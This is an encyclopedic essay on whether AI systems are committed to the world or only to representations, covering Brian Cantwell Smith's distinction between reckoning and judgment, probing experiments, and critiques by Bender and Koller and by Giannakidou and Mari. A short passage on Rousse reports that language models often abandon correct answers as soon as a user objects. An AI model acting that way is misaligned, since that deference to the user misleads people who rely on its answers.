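# Whether AI systems are committed to representations or to the things represented

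## What the question asks

Language models and image generators produce sentences and pictures about things such as cities, people and diseases. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems are committed to the things themselves or only to the sentences and pictures. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that AI systems handle representations without any commitment to the world those representations describe. Both "representation" and "commitment" have several meanings, and much of the disagreement depends on which meaning a writer has in mind.

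### Vehicle, content and object

A printed map of a city shows a footbridge across the river at the end of Mill Lane. The ink and paper are the map's *vehicle*, the physical item that does the representing. The map's *content* is how it represents the city as being, including that there is a footbridge at this spot. The *object* is the city itself. If a flood carries the bridge away, the object changes. The vehicle and content stay the same, but the content is now false.

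An outdated map of a city still represents that city. If it didn't, it couldn't be wrong about the city. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, makes the general point that misrepresentation is also representation.

People confuse the content of a representation with its object more easily than they confuse a map with a city. In *On What There Is*, the logician Quine (1948) invents a philosopher called McX, who never confuses the Parthenon with the idea of the Parthenon, since only the building is visible. But McX decides that Pegasus, the winged horse, must be an idea in people's minds, because otherwise the word would be about nothing. Quine replies that people who deny that Pegasus exists are not talking about an idea. He also borrows Gottlob Frege's example of "Morning Star" and "Evening Star", which differ in meaning but name the same body, as people learned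 by observing the sky.

The same mistake appears in writing about AI. An online post on interpretability, *What the hell is a representation anyway*, treats the lines on a map as the vehicle and the territory as the content. That usage leaves no good way to describe the map after the flood, when it still shows a bridge that no longer exists.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that the match between a map and a city is a cause of the walker's success in the ordinary sense, because changing the map to be more or less like the city makes the walker do better or worse. This holds only up to a point, since a map with too much detail takes more effort to use than it saves. They extend the idea to the rat's hippocampus, where certain cells tend to fire together in a pattern that resembles the distances between places. A rat can use this inner map to find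 food in a maze without outside landmarks, and no person has to read the map for it.

### When a representation is available to a system

The city map needs a reader to guide anyone, whereas the rat's map is an *available* representation, one that the system itself can use in producing what it does. Many things carry information that they cannot use themselves. Müller retells an Australian joke about a "weather rock" that hangs from a tree beside a sign explaining that a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. The rock carries information about the weather, and even about temperature, since it expands in the heat, though nobody could easily read that off. But only something outside the rock can read any of this information. Computer files can be similar. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the same string of bits can be decoded as a picture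 or as music, depending on the decoder.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish several reasons why a system might not use the information a state carries. The information may be irrelevant to the system's goals, such as the texture of the maze walls for a rat that is after food. It may also be relevant but in a form that the next stage of processing cannot read. The signals that leave the retina contain what is needed to tell one object from another, but making that information explicit takes a good deal of further processing. Usability therefore depends on who or what does the reading. An encrypted file represents its original contents only for someone with the key, and a retina might represent objects for its owner but not for an eavesdropper with a simple decoder. Usability also depends on wiring, because the rest of the system cannot use a state it has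 no connection to, whatever the state's format.

For neural networks, this becomes a difference between two kinds of experiment. Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate it with grammar in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", matching the verb to the plural "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet". Researchers can train a *probe*, a small separate model, to read "singular" or "plural" off the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. An *intervention* tests whether it does. When researchers erased the information about number, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it had been relying on that information.

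Probe results alone deserve some suspicion. Baker and colleagues note that experiments have found decodable information with no causal effect. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a mathematical result showing that as models grow, so does the number of possible chance correlations between their activity and whatever property a researcher is looking for. A successful probe of a very large network may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

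A state that a system uses may still not be a representation if nothing would count as its being wrong. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires error to be a failure within the system's own organization, not just a mismatch that an onlooker notices. If someone sprays the weather rock with a garden hose, anyone who trusts the sign will wrongly believe that it is raining, but the rock itself has made no mistake. Theories of content, such as teleosemantics (on which a state represents whatever selection or training shaped it to track), were developed largely to explain where a system's own standard of error could come from.

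### Four senses of commitment

Unlike availability, which is about what a system can use, commitment is about what it is answerable to. The word "commitment" covers at least four different things, and one example sentence is enough to distinguish them: "There is a footbridge at the end of Mill Lane."

A statement's *ontological commitments* are the things that must exist for it to be true. Quine's criterion applies to statements rewritten in formal logic, where our example begins with "∃x", read "there is at least one thing x such that". A theory is committed to whatever must be among the values of x for the theory to be true. Our sentence is committed to a footbridge. By the same test, saying that there are prime numbers between 1000 and 1010 commits a person to numbers, but saying that there are no centaurs does not commit anyone to centaurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological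 Commitment* adds that the criterion applies to theories first, and to persons only through the theories they accept. A sentence can therefore have this kind of commitment whoever or whatever produced it. But the criterion applies only to *interpreted* theories, since uninterpreted marks have no truth conditions, so whether a language model's output has even this kind of commitment depends on whether its words mean anything.

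*Assertoric commitment* is what a speaker takes on by asserting something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion traces one version of the idea to Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a person who asserts something becomes liable to penalties if it is false. Robert Brandom stresses that the speaker must defend the claim against legitimate challenges, while hearers gain the right to repeat it and draw conclusions from it. If a clerk at the tourist office tells a walker about the footbridge and the walker asks, "How do you know?", the clerk can give grounds or pass the question on to the city surveyor. As John MacFarlane summarizes the idea, the speaker can escape the obligation entirely only by withdrawing the claim.

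*Existential commitment*, a term from Smith and the philosopher John Haugeland, means having a stake of one's own in whether the world is as one represents it. It is unrelated to the logician's "there is". In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) quotes Smith's demand that there be right and wrong for a system and that the difference "must matter, to it". Smith wrote that most computational systems "don't give a damn." *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) applies the point to ChatGPT. ChatGPT can extract patterns and keep its statements consistent but, on this view, lacks the direction toward reality that would let it judge what is true.

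*Practical commitment* is what a system aims at, and it is fairly easy to have. Millière and Buckner describe an account by Patrick Butlin on which a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Many programs built on language models arguably qualify. Butlin treats having desires as a further condition that is harder to meet, so on his account a system can pursue a goal without wanting it.

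The footbridge example shows that these can occur separately. If the sentence is printed in a guidebook, it is true only if there is a footbridge, but the book has no claim to defend, nothing at stake and no destination. A delivery robot with the bridge in its route file heads for the end of Mill Lane. Its aim depends on the bridge, but it has asserted nothing, and Smith would add that it doesn't care whether it rolls into the river. A dog that has to cross before the water rises has a great deal at stake but has also asserted nothing. Smith also wanted an understander to take *itself* to be a knower, though, and the dog may not do that.

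The contested case is assertoric commitment without a stake. If residents challenge a municipal chatbot's answers and it responds by giving grounds or retracting, a follower of Brandom could say that it is bound by what it has printed, whether or not anything matters to it. Smith would hardly have been satisfied with that. The senses of commitment are also not fully independent, since anyone who sincerely asserts our sentence about the footbridge also accepts that the footbridge exists. But a speaker who asserts that there is no footbridge has just as much to defend, without any ontological commitment to a footbridge.

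### What the systems learn to do

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In the main phase of training, called pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text through a neural network, often trillions of words. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its score, the *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, added up over the text:

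$$L = -\sum_i \log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

Suppose the text reads "at the end of Mill Lane" and the network has reached "Mill". Giving "Lane" a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss (using natural logarithms), while giving it a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection. The result is a *base model*, which is good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions.

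Posttraining turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers first train it further on selected prompts paired with suitable responses. Then people rank alternative responses, usually by how helpful, honest and harmless they are, and more training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. Unlike in pretraining, a rater who knows about the flood can rank the answer that mentions it above the one that sends people to the bridge, so a fact about the river affects the weights. But the network receives only the rater's preference between two pieces of text, and a rater who has not heard about the flood will reward the wrong answer just as readily.

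An image generator turns a written description into an array of pixels. In the common "diffusion" design, it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step. It is trained to predict the noise that developers have added to existing pictures, most of which have captions.

This is why people doubt that such systems have anything to do with the world. The formula above contains only tokens and probabilities. Suppose a footbridge still stands in one city and has gone in another, but through some improbable error people in the second city keep writing exactly what they would have written if it were still there. The two bodies of text are identical, so any given model gets the same loss on both. A surveyor who doubts the map can walk down to the river and check, but pretraining on a fixed body of text has no step that checks the text against the world.

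Training a language model to predict tokens doesn't show that predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call the inference from the first to the second the *redescription fallacy*. It ignores posttraining, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of the system. A model may best meet an objective about symbols by tracking what the symbols are about. For example, most of the text about streets and rivers describes real ones, so the layout of the streets leaves regularities in the text. A network that contained something like a street plan could predict directions between two places that no writer had ever connected, while a network that had only stored common phrases would do worse and so have a higher loss.

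There is at least one clean demonstration that this can happen. Researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, and could then read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to "flip" a square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Later work, which Millière and Buckner also report, suggests that the network relies on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent method. A bigger reservation is that Othello is an unusually favorable case, because a complete record of moves determines the position on the board. Writing about the world doesn't determine facts such as whether a bridge is still standing. Finding out how much of the result carries over to models of ordinary text requires experiments on those models, since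 it can't be inferred from the loss function.

### The positions

Smith holds that present AI systems lack existential commitment, in that they calculate with representations but nothing about the world those representations describe matters to them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, because its training data leaves out the link between words and things. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that a model's words could still refer to real things if the model counts as part of a community whose past use ties those words to the things they name. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training, especially on human preferences, can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world outside language. Another position, drawing on Brandom, is that a system's commitment to an assertion depends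 on whether other speakers hold it to what it has printed. There is a parallel dispute about whether image generators represent only pictures or also the scenes the pictures show.

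## The view that AI systems have no commitment to the world

Smith was a programmer before he turned to philosophy. He wrote machine-language code for physics laboratories in Canada and the United States as a young man, and for his doctorate at MIT he designed a programming language that could represent its own workings. In *Computational Reflections*, his last book, he traced his later work to confusions he encountered while building that language, about which things inside a computer are signs and which are the things signified. *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) asked the more basic question of how there come to be objects for anyone to refer to. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* then applied his answer to AI. Smith argued there that AI systems lack existential commitment, and his argument relies heavily on the 1996 book.

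### Objects as an achievement

Smith thought the hard part for a mind was dividing the world into objects, not noticing them, and he called this dividing *registration*. *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (Toribio, 1999) quotes his gloss on the verb "register": "parse, make sense of as, find there to be, structure". On Smith's account, physics describes forces and fields spread through space and time, and it doesn't need to settle where a chair ends and the floor begins. A chair consists of physical stuff, but people count that stuff as one thing because they want to sit down. Smith was not claiming that people make objects up. He thought the world limits how it can be divided, and he wanted a position between pure invention and the idea that the world comes already divided into objects.

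Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, a review of the 2019 book, picks out a good example, which is that the number of islands in an archipelago depends on how small an outcrop one counts. Smith thought that most of the world is like this, and he used the point to explain the history of AI. Early symbolic programs received ready-made symbols for discrete objects with definite properties, so their designers had done the registering before the program started. Smith gave neural networks real credit for starting lower down, with pixels, and finding patterns through huge numbers of weak correlations.

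Language models look like a step back in this respect. Mitchell argues in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that they get the world "on a silver platter", because the people who wrote the text had already divided it into bridges, streets and rivers. This is partly right, but inheriting categories can't by itself rule out commitment to the world. Children inherit most of theirs, and according to Toribio, Smith accepted that whole language communities can share the responsibility for registering things. A system's commitment would depend on whether it can discover that an inherited category fits the world badly, and change it.

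### What representation is for

Smith described an ordinary sunflower that turns with the sun and droops when the sun goes behind a redwood, though he admitted that the example rests on a myth about sunflowers. The light drives the plant, so its behavior can be explained without mentioning representation. Smith then imagined a "super-sunflower" that keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute when the sun is behind the tree, so that it is already roughly facing the sun when the sun comes out. While the sun is hidden, the plant keeps in step with it even though the sun has no effect on the plant. Drossbucket's *The middle distance* (2019) collects this and two more realistic cases from Smith's 1996 book.

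In one of these, a computer stores a string of 32 bits together with a six-bit count of how many of them are ones. If there are 19 ones, the count is 010011. When a cosmic ray flips a bit, the string has 18 or 20 ones but the count is still 19, and the mismatch reveals the fault. The count would be useless if it drifted at random or if it changed automatically whenever the string changed. Smith called the range between these extremes, complete irrelevance and rigid coupling, the "middle distance". He also described two worlds in which representation could never arise. One is a mass of interlocking gears, where nothing can move without moving everything else, and the other is a scatter of particles that never interact.

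Toribio points out that separation also makes error possible. The ordinary sunflower can't be wrong about where the sun is, but the super-sunflower can if it turns a little too fast. On this view, representation is a way of behaving properly toward things that are not currently acting on you. That includes most things, such as yesterday, the far side of the hill, or a footbridge in another city.

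Smith did not think that the super-sunflower takes the sun to be an object. He said that to do so, a system has to exploit the separation, not merely compensate for it. He gave no example of this, but a commenter on Drossbucket did. Someone who sees fish in a stream can walk away, fetch bait and a net, ask a friend to get the frying pan ready, and come back. The plan makes sense only if there are fish in the stream while nobody is looking at them, so the person is responding to the fish and not to a glimpse of them.

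Smith never really explained how a creature gets from the sunflower's trick to the angler's plan. Toribio complains that Smith says very little about how the interaction between a proto-subject and a proto-object produces a structured world, and that he offers a recipe for a theory more than a theory. Unless someone can say what process makes a person register objects, nobody can look inside a machine and establish that the process is missing. Smith's argument about AI therefore has to rest on what systems visibly can and can't do, together with the conditions he sets.

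### Reckoning and judgment

A system shows *deference* if it corrects its representation when that representation conflicts with the world. For example, a walker who finds no footbridge where the map shows one defers to the world by correcting the map.

Deference is one part of what Smith required for taking an object as an object. The system must also be directed at reality, as a surveyor updating a map is concerned with the river rather than the document. It must be able to tell objects from representations of them, and so must understand that erasing a bridge from the map removes nothing from the river. It must also be able to tell what is actual from what is merely possible, and both from what is impossible. Suppose two reports place the same bridge on two different rivers. Anyone who knows that this is impossible can tell, before seeing either river, that at least one report is wrong,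 and so has a reason to go and look. A system with no sense of the impossible would not notice the conflict. Finally, the system must care about these differences.

*Reckoning* is what a system does when it handles representations without meeting these conditions. It may do so superbly, and people can interpret the results, but it does not understand what the representations are about and can't hold them to account. *Judgment* is the thinking of a system that does meet the conditions. Haugeland opened an essay on cognitive science with Thomas Hobbes's remark of 1651 that "reasoning is but reckoning", and took it to be the earliest expression of the computational view of thought. By Smith's definition, computers do reckon, but Hobbes was wrong to equate reasoning with reckoning.

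"Judgment" has a second meaning in the 2019 book, and Drossbucket admits to some confusion about it. Smith also uses the word for the quality missing in a person who "lacks judgment", which involves wisdom, prudence and even virtue. Someone can take objects as objects without having this quality. A three-year-old who wants one particular lost bear, and rejects an identical new one, takes the bear as an object if anybody does, but nobody would call the child prudent. So "AI lacks judgment" could mean that AI doesn't take objects as objects or that it isn't wise, and a chatbot's foolish advice is evidence only for the second claim.

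### The stick in the drive

Smith criticized a movement in cognitive science that explains intelligence through a body's interaction with its surroundings. He thought the movement important, but he denied that a direct causal link to a thing amounts to being oriented toward it. In his most concrete example, someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer starts copying, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick.

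Smith's complaint was that the computer cannot represent the two cases as different. The user meant a particular stick, but the command picks out whatever is in the slot when it runs. The swap shows that the computer was only ever dealing with whatever was in the slot. Without a swap, that is the user's stick, so it is easy to describe the computer as dealing with the stick the user meant. As Drossbucket quotes him, Smith says the computer can't distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular object that fits the description at that instant.

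Stricter checks would leave fewer possible impostors, but the program's target would still be whatever passes the check. Many sticks carry a serial number, for example, and a program could note the number when the user clicks and refuse to copy if it has changed. This would defeat the trickster in the story, but not one who had given the second stick the same number. The program's target would then be "whatever is in the drive and has number 4471", which is still a description, though a narrower one. A secret key locked inside the stick's chip would narrow it further.

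A description can also fail by excluding the right object. *Pointing to a Flower*, an online post, considers several ways to specify a particular flower and gives a counterexample to each. The flower can't be defined as a certain set of molecules, because most of its molecules get replaced, or as whatever lies within a certain boundary, because it may move. Nor can it be defined as whatever looks like the original view of it, because it may wilt, and another flower may look the same. Similarly, if the program recognizes a USB stick by an identifier that reformatting changes, it will reject the right stick after the user reformats it. The user would say that it's the same stick with a new number. The user took the number as evidence of which stick it was, whereas the program treated the number as settling the matter.

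That difference seems more important than how many properties the program checks. But a programmer could make the number count as evidence too. A program could log when sticks come and go, compare the files on a stick with a record of what used to be there, and infer that the number must have changed. It would then be tracking a stick through time, even while the stick is in somebody's pocket, much as the super-sunflower tracks the sun. Smith's example shows that a bare copy command does nothing like this, but it doesn't rule out a program that does.

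People would also fail a test that required them to notice the swap. If a thief at an airport exchanges a traveler's black suitcase for an identical one, the traveler confidently wheels the wrong case away, because the light reaching the traveler's eyes reveals the swap no better than the signals reaching the computer do. But a traveler who is told about the swap understands at once that this case was the wrong one all along, even while it seemed right, and goes looking for the other. A copy command cannot take in such news. A fair test would therefore examine what a system can do when it learns that a swap has happened.

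Smith's own explanation supports this. He wrote that representation works "via a vast network of social practices" to let systems behave appropriately toward what lies beyond their immediate causal reach. The traveler relies on a luggage tag, a receipt and an airline's lost-property desk. But on this version of the test, a present-day AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and uses tools, is much harder to dismiss than the copy command of 2019. An agent that receives the message "someone swapped the stick" can ask for the first stick back, copy the file again and delete it from the wrong one. Anyone who still denies that the agent is committed to the particular stick needs a further condition, and caring is the obvious candidate from Smith's list.

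### How a mechanism could answer to distant things

Brains face the same difficulty as the computer in the USB example, since they too can respond only to what physically reaches them. Smith took this up in *Computational Reflections*, a book mostly about the foundations of computer science, which MIT Press published in May 2026, the year after his death. He calls a property *effective* if it can make something happen physically, such as turning on a switch. Almost none of a thing's properties are effective. One of Smith's examples of a property that isn't effective is being the shirt that his grandmother sewed for him. Another is being what he is thinking about as he writes, which is true of the Andromeda galaxy but has no effect on it, since it is more than two million light years away. Being the user's own USB stick isn't an effective property either.

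Smith complains that computer scientists have built theories only of the effective side. In the usual theory of programming languages, the "meaning" of a piece of data is something within the machine's reach, such as a storage location, so an employee's record in a payroll program would mean a place in memory rather than the employee. He says working programmers know the difference well and have to keep track of it constantly.

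Smith held that nothing counts as computing unless its states are about something, so he did not think that computers manipulate meaningless marks. His contrast between reckoning and judgment is therefore between two kinds of system whose states have content. Systems that only reckon lack a relation of their own to the things their states are about.

In the book's postscript, Smith asks how a physical process could defer to things that can't affect it. His early programming languages offer a small example, because their rules guarantee that simplifying an expression never changes what it stands for. The machine turns "(+ 2 3)" into "5", and both stand for the number five, which no machine can touch. Human brains, he says, prove that something similar is possible on a much larger scale, although so far they offer little practical guidance on how to build it. He allows that the weights of a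 trained neural network could represent such relations to distant things. The challenging question, he thinks, is what keeps those representations correct.

This position is more open than that of 2019, when Smith wrote that no approach to AI had "even begun to wrestle" with what building judgment would involve. On this view there is no barrier in principle, and the question is now what, in the system or around it, corrects its representations when the world changes. The computer scientist Terry Winograd is more critical in an endorsement on Penguin Random House's website, saying that generative AI produces "coherent hallucinations from tokens" and that this limits its suitability for work requiring understanding and care. Smith is more hopeful in his epilogue, where he writes that people are starting to build artificial instances of the human ability to refer to the world at large.

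### Giving a damn

The demand that a system care goes back to Haugeland's 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", which argued that computers fall short because they "don't give a damn". He meant this at first as a claim about reading, and called the idea existential holism. As Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* explain it, some of what people say makes sense only to someone who has a self that events can enlarge or diminish, through guilt, shame or embarrassment. In Haugeland's example, a translator has to grasp what is embarrassing about an anecdote to put it into German correctly.

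Haugeland's view has held up poorly as a prediction about performance. Language models translate embarrassing stories well and can explain what is embarrassing about them. A defender of Haugeland can plausibly say that the models borrow the relevant sensitivity from the people who wrote their training text. But if so, we can no longer tell from the quality of a translation whether the translator cares.

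Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, revives the argument and applies it to language models in a form that doesn't depend on performance. Drawing on Martin Heidegger, Lemelin argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible. He opposes what he calls "additive" theories, which treat understanding as a stock of abilities, such as parsing, inference and memory, to which a designer might later add caring. On the "transformative" alternative, caring changes what the other abilities are, so a system can't have the rest of understanding without it. The position is coherent, but no improvement in what a model can do would count against it, so its support has to come entirely from the analysis of human understanding.

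Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, tries to make the phrase specific enough to check. He breaks "giving a damn" about what is so into six capacities, and uses a food truck as his example. Somebody who judges that the truck is closed must be able to:

1. follow the norms of the practice, here those of ordering food at a truck;
2. turn impressions (a dark sky, a closing window) into a commitment about what is so;
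3. keep that commitment over time;
4. register when it conflicts with other commitments or with new evidence;
5. revise it when it proves mistaken, and be motivated to;
6. explain all this to others who ask.

Rousse thinks that current language models fall short mainly because their outputs don't function as commitments. When a user objects, a model often gives way at once, even if its first answer was correct. It may write that it was mistaken, but in his view it has only responded to new input, not withdrawn a claim because the facts contradict it. He notes that posttraining on human preferences encourages this by rewarding deference to the user. Smith wanted systems to defer to the world instead, which sometimes means keeping an answer that a person disputes. How often models do so has changed from one generation to the next.

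Many of the capacities on Rousse's list seem like engineering tasks. A developer can give a model a permanent record of what it has asserted and a procedure for checking that record against new evidence. The hard part is the motivation in the fifth capacity, an intrinsic drive to get things right. Rousse asks for this drive because a system without it might smooth over a contradiction in whichever way is statistically convenient.

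### Whether telling the difference requires caring about it

Smith lists telling appearance from reality and caring about the difference as two requirements, which suggests that a system could meet one without the other. People often do this in particular cases. A bored clerk at the surveyor's office knows that the file on a bridge is distinct from the bridge, and may not care whether the two match. But the clerk cares about many other things, such as finding the way home. It is hard to picture a system that reliably tells appearance from reality but cares about nothing at all.

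One argument linking the ability to tell things apart with caring about the difference uses the example of the USB stick. Nothing detectable separates the right stick from the wrong one at the moment of copying, so a system can tell them apart only if it kept a log beforehand or checks afterwards, both of which take effort. A system that never made that effort would lack the distinction when it was needed. Caring about a difference, in this thin sense, means being organized to put effort into keeping track of it. Smith's simplest case, the super-sunflower, already includes this much, since he describes its tracking as in some way essential to the plant's "existence or well-being".

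"Caring" also has a thicker sense, in which being wrong has to feel like something or hurt. Rousse uses both senses. He presents six capacities as the minimal structure of giving a damn, without mentioning feeling. Later he considers a suggestion by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton that a system might have all the normative competence of a self-conscious agent but no experience. He says such a system might act with dependable moral competence and still be unable to give a damn, because it would have no "experiential skin in the game". If that is possible, a system could tell the difference without caring about it in the thicker sense.

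The arguments from Smith's examples support the thin requirement, because they show why an intelligent system has to be built to keep its representations in line with their objects, even at some disadvantage to itself. They don't show that it has to suffer when it fails. David Chapman, a writer on AI and meaning who commented on Drossbucket's review, guessed that the book's key observation is that we don't clearly understand what actually caring about the world could be. He agreed with Smith that AI systems lack such caring entirely. But if we don't clearly understand what caring is, it is hard to be that certain about which systems lack it. The thin requirement can at least be tested. It is also close to the practical commitment that many programs arguably already have, so a follower of Smith who retreats to it gives up much of the original contrast.

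### ChatGPT and the judgment of truth

In *The Human and the Mechanical*, the linguists Anastasia Giannakidou and Alda Mari apply Smith's view to ChatGPT. They begin with how speakers express commitment to the truth of what they say. A person who says "It is raining" is fully committed. "It must be raining" expresses less commitment, and "It might be raining" hardly any. Someone watching the rain through a window can't naturally say "It must be raining", because "must" signals that the speaker is relying on indirect evidence. Grammar thus reflects speakers' judgment about whether something is true, which Giannakidou and Mari call a *veridicality judgment*.

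They divide the basis for this judgment in two. *Exogenous* evidence comes from outside and bears on reality, like the sight of wet streets. The *endogenous* part consists of the speaker's own preferences, expectations and private beliefs, which affect, among other things, which sources the speaker trusts. In work with a colleague they write the strength of the judgment that *p* as

$$\mu(p \mid C \cap \mathcal{B})$$

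where *C* is the outside content and $\mathcal{B}$ is the speaker's set of beliefs and preferences. The value is close to 1 when the speaker considers the content reliable. Two people who read the same report of a collapsed bridge may reach different values because one of them distrusts the newspaper.

They argue that ChatGPT can't make such judgments because it has *C*, in the form of text, but no perspective of its own to supply $\mathcal{B}$. They consider the missing link to reality an even worse problem, since it leaves ChatGPT with no notion of truth beyond what occurs most often in the data. They conclude that ChatGPT can mislead people but can't lie, because lying means departing from one's own view of the truth. For the same reason, they say, it can't even hold false beliefs.

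Some of this follows from a premise that most of Giannakidou and Mari's opponents would reject. They adopt Aristotle's view that only human beings have *logos*, the joint capacity for language and reason, and they say that an inanimate machine lacks it by definition, but a definition can't count as evidence about ChatGPT. The argument from the two kinds of evidence is better, though both halves are open to doubt. People make fully committed assertions on the strength of text alone, and a study that Giannakidou and Mari cite found that flat assertions on social networks overwhelmingly appear with reported evidence, such as a link. A historian of ancient Rome has little but text to rely on. If text can connect the historian to Rome through a chain of writers and copyists, Giannakidou and Mari need a separate argument that it can't connect a model to anything. A system with a camera can also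 check for rain in more or less the way they describe.

Whether a model has a perspective depends on what counts as having one. Posttraining leaves a model with stable tendencies to prefer some answers and trust some sources. Giannakidou and Mari say that ChatGPT can take on expectations from outside but can't develop them on its own, so they would reply that developers put these tendencies there. But upbringing gives people many of their preferences too. Smith's claim that nothing is at stake for the model in having its preferences is more defensible, but it returns to the argument about caring without adding much support for it.

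Mitchell's 2026 restatement, which comes from a talk at a symposium in Smith's memory, contains two claims. The first draws on a children's book in which the Muppet Grover tours a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Mitchell says there is always such a door, however much an AI system trains on, and AI can't yet deal reliably with what lies behind it. This claim is about performance in new situations, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it. Her second claim, which she presents as her own view, is that chatbots which talk about their beliefs and desires have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake. This could be true even of a system that handles novelty very well, so progress on difficult benchmarks weakens only the first claim.

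### Whether the standard is too high

One can accept Smith's description of judgment and still doubt that it is the right standard for machines, since people meet it only some of the time. Smith granted this and treated judgment as a standard to aspire to. But he also concluded that people should use a system without genuine intelligence only where they are ready to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data it relies on. If the people in charge often fail to exercise judgment themselves, it isn't obvious that their decisions will be better than those of a reliable reckoner. That depends on how often each goes wrong, and how badly.

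Smith also gave no criteria for distinguishing tasks that need judgment from those that need only reckoning. Without such criteria, a task may seem to need judgment until a machine does it well. Feats of mental arithmetic, for example, counted as signs of genius until machines could calculate. A utilitarian, who thinks that the right action is the one with the best consequences, might refuse to sort tasks this way at all. If an algorithm works out the consequences correctly, the utilitarian does not also need it to be engaged with the world.

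The suspicion that the requirement was invented to exclude successful machines is weaker here than usual, because Haugeland made his remark in 1979, when computers could do very little with ordinary language. The point about human failure also has a good answer. Rousse insists that the capacities he describes are "not always exercised". People mostly act out of habit, but they can step back when something goes wrong or somebody challenges them, and that ability is what matters. A surveyor who marks the footbridge as sound without visiting it has failed to use a capacity, and the city can demand an explanation, which it could not do with a strain gauge that gave a false reading.

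This answers the charge that people don't really have judgment, but it doesn't yet show that a reliable reckoner is not good enough. The best argument Smith's side has for that is about where reliability comes from. A system's record of success covers only the conditions under which somebody measured it. A route planner that has been right about Mill Lane ten thousand times will be wrong the morning after a flood washes away the bridge, and nobody could tell this from its record. Someone has to notice that conditions have changed and stop relying on the record. The utilitarian needs this too, because a calculation of consequences is only as good as the information about the circumstances that goes into it. But people also notice changes imperfectly, and designers can automate part of the work, for instance by fitting the bridge with a sensor that closes the route when the deck is gone. Smith's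 distinction gives a reason to make sure that something performs this check, but leaves open how much of the checking a person has to do.

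## The view that language models represent language and not the world

Smith thought that a computer's states represent something, but complained that the computer has no stake in what they represent. Other critics grant that a language model represents something, but they think it represents language and not the world.

The view that language models represent language and not the world can mean either that they represent only text, or that they represent the world only as text describes it. Suppose a clerk who has never been to a certain city receives ten thousand letters from its residents. The clerk could make a table of how often each word follows each other word. The table would represent the letters, and no part of it would stand for a street. Or the clerk could work out from the letters how the streets connect, and draw a plan. The plan would represent the city, but at second hand,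 so it would repeat any mistake that most of the residents make. Pretraining on text puts language models in the clerk's position, but doesn't settle whether they end up with something like the table or something like the plan.

### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define *form* as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. They define meaning as a relation

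$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people use expressions. One pair in *M* links "Open the window!" to a speaker's wish that somebody open a particular window. To understand an expression is to get from the expression to the intent. Such intents are about something outside language, in this case a window. The argument then has three premises:

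1. Meaning links expressions to something that is not language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover the link.

It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

To illustrate the third premise, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B used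 to say when A wrote about similar things. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer, and neither did GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same question.

Two narrower cases don't require the ingenuity needed to fight off a bear. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no examples of them running, and then has to produce a program's output. In the other, a model trains on English text and a set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to give the number of dogs jumping in a picture. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, and they attribute the unfairness to what is missing from the training data.

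The first premise is partly a matter of definition. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that, on this account, a system with access only to form fails to understand by definition. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise. They hold that an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to other internal states, so examining a model's training data can't settle what the model means. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a middle position based on Frege's distinction between a word's reference and its sense, which is how "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" differ. If meaning includes sense, a model's internal states may carry some of it. These replies don't help much with the question of what models represent, because states could have rich relations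 to one another and still stand for nothing outside the model.

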